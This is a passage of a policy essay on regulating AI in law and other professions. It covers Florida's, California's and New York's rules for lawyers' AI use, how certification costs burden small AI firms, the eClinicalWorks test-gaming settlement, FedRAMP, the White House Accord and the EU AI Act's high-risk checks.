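Utah has since narrowed its sandbox towards providers that can show they will reach people the market doesn't serve, and the number of participants has fallen sharply. The aim is reasonable, but newcomers now have to meet a condition that law firms don't.

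### Rules for lawyers who use AI

Lawyers have less reason to exclude anyone when they write rules for their own use of AI, because the rules apply to them. They also have an obvious harm to prevent. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that in August 2026 a Florida appeals court found at least 46 AI hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. His law degree, licence and professional duty to check his work had not prevented them.

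Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, reports that a California law taking effect on 1 January 2027 requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify what AI produces and to personally verify every citation they file. The citation rule applies whether the citation came from a chatbot, a junior colleague or an old brief, so it targets the harm regardless of its cause. The law also forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to AI, which is a much vaguer rule. The law firm Holland & Knight interprets it as allowing AI research and drafting as long as the lawyer remains responsible for the judgment.

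New York's guidelines cover more topics. The New York State Bar Association's governing body approved the *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October 2026. They address confidentiality, supervision and fees, with separate guidelines for AI agents and public-facing AI systems. The guidelines are advisory, since the association is a voluntary body and the courts discipline lawyers.

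The fee rules are the strongest evidence that the legal profession is not only protecting its income. Captain Compliance, which sells compliance software, reports in *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) that lawyers may bill for checking AI's work but not for the time it saved. If a contract used to take ten hours at $300 an hour and now takes one hour to check, the client should pay $300 instead of $3,000. Alabama's state bar has also warned lawyers against inflated bills while encouraging them to use AI.

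#### Florida's "never"

The Florida Bar's proposal is harder to judge. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reported on 3 December that under the proposal, AI agents should never take depositions (the questioning of witnesses under oath before trial), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment.

The proposal's general reason is that agents run into risks their users don't foresee. An agent that manages a lawyer's calendar might set other agents to read emails and record meetings, and each task could breach a legal or ethical duty. The proposal would also have lawyers tell clients when they are talking to an AI or when an agent is recording them. Lawyers should also warn clients that their own chats with an outside AI service may not have the legal protection that keeps conversations with a lawyer private. These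 warnings protect clients at almost no cost.

There is also a decent argument for the ban on negotiation. A settlement is usually final, as Dela Torre found out, so an agent that accepts a bad offer can't take it back. But a milder rule could deal with that. The client could agree to the use of an agent, the lawyer could set a minimum, and no deal would be binding until the lawyer approved it.

Florida's proposal could limit price competition for small claims, which are expensive to handle. Suppose a client has a $10,000 claim and a firm charges a third. A new firm whose agents negotiate hundreds of claims at once might charge a tenth, leaving the client $2,333 better off if the settlement were the same. The proposal would bar that firm however good its results were. It applies only to lawyers, so the insurer on the other side could presumably use AI to negotiate.

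The proposal would not bind anyone directly, because the Florida Bar's advisory ethics opinions are not binding (Florida Bar, 2024). Grievance committees can't base a case on them, according to Rumberger's *The Florida Bar Provides Guidance on Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Most lawyers will probably follow one anyway, since few want to have to justify ignoring it to a disciplinary committee. In its 2024 opinion, the bar had already told lawyers not to leave claims negotiation to AI. An ethics committee was due to vote on the new text in the second week of December 2026, and the bar's governors would probably take the final vote in the spring.

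### How the rules and disputes score

The table lists the rules for the public first and the rules for lawyers last. It scores Nippon's lawsuit as if a court had granted the order the company has asked for.

| Rule | Named harm | Same bar | Outcome over identity | Independent judge | Passable path | Limited reach | Learning | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's ban, as applied to Upsolve | part | yes | no | yes | no | part | no | ? |
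| Order sought in Nippon Life | part | no | no | yes | no | no | no | Not granted |
| Colorado's non-prosecution policy | yes | part | part | yes | part | yes | part | ? |
| Utah and Arizona programmes | yes | part | yes | yes | part | yes | part | Few complaints of harm in Utah |
| Florida's proposed opinion | part | yes | no | no | no | part | part | Not adopted |
| California's rules for lawyers | yes | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | part | Not yet in force |
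| New York State Bar guidelines | part | yes | ? | no | yes | yes | part | ? |

New York's ban is rated "yes" for having an independent judge because the attorney general and the courts enforce it, and neither competes with Upsolve. The ban still excludes a volunteer who could prove that his advice was good. The two bar associations are rated "no" because practising lawyers write rules that also bind their competitors. This conflict of interest matters little in New York, where the fee guideline costs lawyers money. It matters more in Florida, where the ban on negotiation would most affect firms that compete by using agents.

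Florida could keep most of its proposal and replace "never" with conditions that a careful firm can meet. New York could let Upsolve's volunteers work for two years under a lawyer's supervision and compare their clients' results with those of people who answered alone. For chatbots, the most useful first step would probably be to require California's citation check of any company that sells legal help. Software can run the check in seconds, so it would cost a start-up little, and it would have caught the fake decision that ChatGPT generated for Dela Torre.

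## Could certification protect the largest AI companies instead of the professions?

A citation check costs a legal start-up little, but audits, clinical trials and security reviews take skilled people weeks or months. They cost about the same for a firm with 5,000 users as for one with 2 million. So if a state opens medicine or law to any AI that passes a test, only the largest companies may be able to afford the test. The two most prominent schemes for AI haven't had that effect, because one is voluntary and the other doesn't apply until December 2027.

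### What a check costs per user

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites two estimates of what the European Union's AI Act could cost developers, one of up to 17% of a system's total cost and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. For a start-up that spends €500,000 building a system, 17% is €85,000, while a lump sum of €400,000 is 80% of its budget. For a firm that spends €50 million, the same lump sum is less than 1%. Both figures are upper limits that researchers estimated before the checks applied, so the real costs may be lower.

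AI companies also change their products often, and each new version may need another test. *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026) describes a new certificate for AI agents that involves retesting every quarter. Suppose the first assessment costs €400,000, each retest costs €50,000, and the cheapest insurance policy costs €50,000 a year. A firm that releases its original product and three new versions in the first year, then four new versions in each later year, would pay €600,000 in the first year and €250,000 a year after that.

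| | Large firm, 2 million users | Small firm, 5,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per user, first year | €0.30 | €120 |
| Cost per user, each later year | €0.13 | €50 |

If each user brings in €20 a year after other expenses, the large firm earns €40 million and can easily pay. The small firm earns €100,000 and would need 12,500 users to cover the yearly bill. It could break even by releasing one new version a year instead of four, but its users would wait up to a year for improvements that the large firm delivers every three months.

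In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm gains when a standard raises its rivals' cost of producing each extra unit. A fixed certification cost doesn't raise the cost of each extra unit, but it keeps small firms from starting or makes them leave.

A start-up may also need a competitor's help to get certified. Marino and Lane point out that AI systems often combine dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and that the problem of checking a supplier's claims without seeing its data or model is still unsolved. A small firm that builds on a large company's model may therefore depend on that company for the evidence, much as new makers of contact lenses needed data owned by established ones.

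Marino and Lane's solution is to automate compliance. One program would inspect an AI system continuously, and another would fix any problems the first found. They argue that human checkers can't keep up, because a system may have changed by the time they finish. Automation could cut the cost of each retest to almost nothing, which would help small firms most. But an inspection program that passes unsafe systems would be worse than a slow human inspector. Marino and Lane propose goals for these programs but don't report any results.

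### The health records precedent

The United States has run a large certification scheme for software. In 2009 Congress offered money to doctors and hospitals that replaced paper records with certified electronic records software, and the payments eventually exceeded $30 billion. From 2015 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, also cut payments to those that hadn't switched. Companies could still legally sell uncertified software, but few doctors had reason to buy it.

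The federal health department wrote the criteria. An accredited laboratory watched the software perform set tasks, such as recording a prescription, warning of a drug interaction and exporting a summary of the patient's record. The software company paid the laboratory and the certifier. Test fees were in the tens of thousands of dollars, but rewriting the software cost far more. Developers had already adapted to the 2011 and 2014 criteria, and the department estimated that its 2015 criteria would cost them a few hundred million dollars in total.

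The scheme helped small firms in two ways. A company could certify a single function, such as electronic prescribing, without building a whole records system. It could also carry a certificate over to a new version without a full retest if the changes didn't weaken the certified functions.

By the department's own count, the number of developers with certified products still fell by 22% between the 2011 and 2014 criteria, from about 1,000 to about 800. The cost of recertifying probably explains some of the fall, but some developers merged, and the subsidy had attracted many companies that might have failed anyway. Every developer faced the new criteria at once, so there is no comparison group to separate these causes.

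#### Passing the test without meeting it

One of the largest vendors, eClinicalWorks, agreed in May 2017 to pay $155 million to settle US Justice Department claims. Certified software had to be able to look up any drug by its standard code. According to the government, eClinicalWorks knew in advance which 16 codes the laboratory would use and typed those 16 into its program. The government also alleged that the software didn't reliably check for drug interactions. The settlement did not establish liability. A technician who worked for New York City found the problems and brought the case as a whistleblower. In 2019 another vendor, Greenway Health, paid $57 million to settle similar claims.

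Certification in this case may have hurt honest competitors as well as patients. A vendor that built the full drug database paid for the work, while the government said eClinicalWorks got the same certificate for much less.

Secret test data and checks of the software in working clinics would make this kind of cheating harder. The department had planned random checks in clinics, but it stopped requiring them four months after the settlement. It also let developers declare for themselves that they met more than half of the criteria. These changes made certification cheaper for small firms but removed a safeguard that the eClinicalWorks case had just shown to be useful.

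A company can beat a test without making false statements. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, prove that a regulator who sees only test results can admit every compliant firm and deter all others only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails. Suppose a diagnostic program must be right more than 70% of the time for men and for women. One program scores 95% for men and 55% for women, and another has the reverse scores, so both fail. But a company that sends each patient to one of the two at random scores 75% for both groups and passes. If the regulator rejects every result that such a mixture could produce, it also rejects an honest program that scores 75% for everyone.

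Singh and colleagues say that a checklist of several requirements can create this problem even if each requirement works well alone. Their model includes an entry fee but no small markets. In practice, a safe firm would stay out if its whole market were worth less than the fee.

### Selling cloud software to the government

American federal agencies generally require cloud services to have an authorization from FedRAMP, a security programme that began in 2011. It was meant to save money by letting a company prove its security once instead of separately to each agency. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that estimates of what an authorization costs ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions.

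A company also usually needed an agency to sponsor its application. An agency has little reason to sponsor a product it hasn't used and can't yet buy, so the rule favoured companies that already sold to the government. In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a redesign, called 20x, whose first pilot dropped the sponsor requirement and accepted automated evidence of security. Dropping the requirement may help a new firm more than cheaper paperwork, because a firm can't guarantee itself a sponsor by spending more.

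### Who writes the test and who pays the auditor

The table compares these two schemes with the two that matter most for AI.

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who pays the checker | Help for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Federal health department | The software company | Can certify one function at a time |
| FedRAMP | Federal government | The cloud company | No sponsor needed in the 2025 pilot |
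| White House Accord | Each company, for its own controls | The AI company | None specified |
| EU checks on high-risk AI | EU law and European standards bodies | The AI company, which often checks itself | Lower fees, simpler documents, priority in sandboxes |

#### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. In December they agreed on deadlines, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each board will aim to meet by then to review compliance.

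The AI labs' promises to hire safety auditors are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Desai points out that the Accord doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding auditor while another hired the firm that had designed its controls, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so stricter qualifications for auditors would probably bring it business. Her criticism is still sound. But a rule that admitted only firms with decades of accounting experience would create a barrier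 to entry for auditors too.

How auditors are paid can change what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and their factories then polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, which would also suit small firms if each company paid in proportion to its sales.

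The Accord isn't much of an entry barrier now, since companies that haven't signed it can still sell whatever they could before. That could change if the government makes it binding, which it is considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If officials copied the six companies' internal standards into law, competitors would have to meet a test that incumbents had written to fit their own methods. At least one official on the task force knows this danger. Andrew Ferguson, a vice-chair, opposed the table saw rule when he was FTC chairman because it would help one patent holder.

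#### Europe's high-risk checks

The EU AI Act sets requirements for data quality, human oversight, accuracy and other aspects of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Most makers of these systems will check their own compliance. But if the AI is in a product that already needs an outside check, as many medical devices do, one of Europe's notified bodies will assess it. An AI system that diagnoses patients would therefore usually face a more expensive process than one that sorts job applications.

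European standards bodies write the detailed standards, and a firm that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. Companies send experts to the committees, and a large company can spare an engineer for years of meetings more easily than a ten-person firm can. To offset this, the Act lowers fees for small firms, lets them file simpler documents and gives them priority in regulatory sandboxes. But fees are likely to be a small part of the cost, as with American device clearance.

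An amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for most uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives small firms time to prepare, but it also helps companies that are ready to sell now. High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin are exempt from most of them until their design changes significantly, so these companies can use the extra time to get more products exempted. A firm started in 2029 will have to pass the checks from the first day. Frequent updates may end many of the exemptions quickly, though a company could also hold back a useful redesign to keep one.

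### How much do AI companies shape the rules?

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. The interviews are two years old and record opinions, not measurements of influence, but they suggest that certification too strict for new entrants was not the experts' main fear.

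A newer study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), did measure one channel, the technical evidence in public comments. It analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, we would expect the reverse.

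Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. But the study uses citations to measure evidence, and a company may persuade officials without citing any. It also didn't test whether the final policies followed anyone's advice. Tran and colleagues note that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, none of which appears in their data. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so some companies may leave the detailed arguments to them.

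*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that standards come to suit large firms because officials who lack expertise ask the leading companies for advice, and those companies present their own procedures as best practice. Competitors with different technology or less money then struggle to comply. The paper also cites a 2025 letter in which OpenAI asked the US government to ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor that it described as state-controlled. The security concern may be justified, but OpenAI also has a commercial motive, as the steel companies did when they opposed plastic conduit, even though some of the concern about its toxic fumes was justified.

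Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A property developer had paid for a ballot proposal with strong privacy protections, and legislators hurried through their own law to head it off. Dickinson says that lobbyists helped soften the wording, and that large firms could absorb the costs more easily than small advertising technology firms. But the law exempted most small businesses. It applied to firms with revenue over $25 million, with data on large numbers of people, or with at least half their revenue from selling personal data. Small advertising firms fell into the last group because of their business rather than their size, so the law may have burdened them most for a good reason.

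### Could a certificate help newcomers?

Certification can also help unknown firms. A hospital has little reason to believe the safety claims of a start-up it has never heard of, while a famous company can rely on its name. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that buyers of AI face Akerlof's lemons problem, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Companies have a reason to say little about their systems' weaknesses, because competitors and opponents in court can use what they publish. Independent certification would let careful firms prove that they are careful. In a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% thought that responsible AI practices made financial success more likely, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. A certificate might help a careful start-up raise money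 from such investors.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose several tiers of certification, so that the cost rises with how much a firm wants to prove. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many responsible organisations already have, and higher tiers would require proof that the AI benefits people in use. They acknowledge that industry could capture the certifiers, and call for public-interest governance, disclosure of conflicts of interest and regular comparisons between certifiers.

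Tiers would help, but the evidence the proposal treats as already available comes from the largest developers, which run extensive tests and keep monitoring logs. A five-person firm may have no such evidence. Proving long-term benefit also takes many users over a long time, so incumbents would reach the top tier first. If hospitals then bought only from that tier, newcomers could not get the users they needed to qualify.

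Buyers can turn a voluntary certificate into a requirement without any law. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how this happened with SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that handle customers' data. Large customers began to insist on it, so suppliers needed it to win contracts. No legislature has to approve such a requirement, so nobody has to hold a sunrise review or consider a milder rule. A public hospital could avoid this problem by accepting a lower tier of certification for a small trial of a product. The trial would also produce the evidence needed for a higher tier.

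### Duties for the largest companies only

Many supporters of AI regulation answer the charge that it protects big companies by saying the rules should apply only to those companies, since a duty that a start-up doesn't have can't keep it out of the market. The largest developers also train the most capable models and have the most users, so their mistakes can do the most damage.

The AI Act takes this approach to general-purpose models. If training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. California's 2025 law on advanced AI reserved its heaviest duties for developers that had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and had annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on another company's model is far below these limits. Even for a new competitor to the largest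 developers, the cost would be small. If it spent $500 million on training, a $5 million audit would add 1%.

Comparing the harm prevented with the cost also supports the reply. Suppose the €600,000 of first-year checks in the earlier example prevent an average of €1 of harm per user. The checks would then prevent €2 million of harm at the large firm, well above their cost, but only €5,000 at the small one. On these numbers, a regulator should require the full check only from firms with more than 600,000 users.

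But a company's size is a poor guide to risk in medicine, therapy and law. Suppose a therapy chatbot has 5,000 suicidal users and a check would prevent an average of €200 of harm to each. The check would prevent €1 million of harm and be worth its cost, although the company couldn't afford it. Exempting the company would leave those users unprotected, and charging it the full cost would close it. The state could instead pay part of the bill, or limit the company to a small number of supervised patients while it collects evidence, as Utah has done with prescription renewals.

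A sharp threshold also gives firms a reason to stay below it. If the full check began at 600,000 users, crossing that number would cost a firm €600,000. Phasing the requirements in as the firm grows would avoid this. Even then, a duty limited to the largest companies protects the public only if it is demanding, but under the Accord those companies write their own standards and choose their own auditors.
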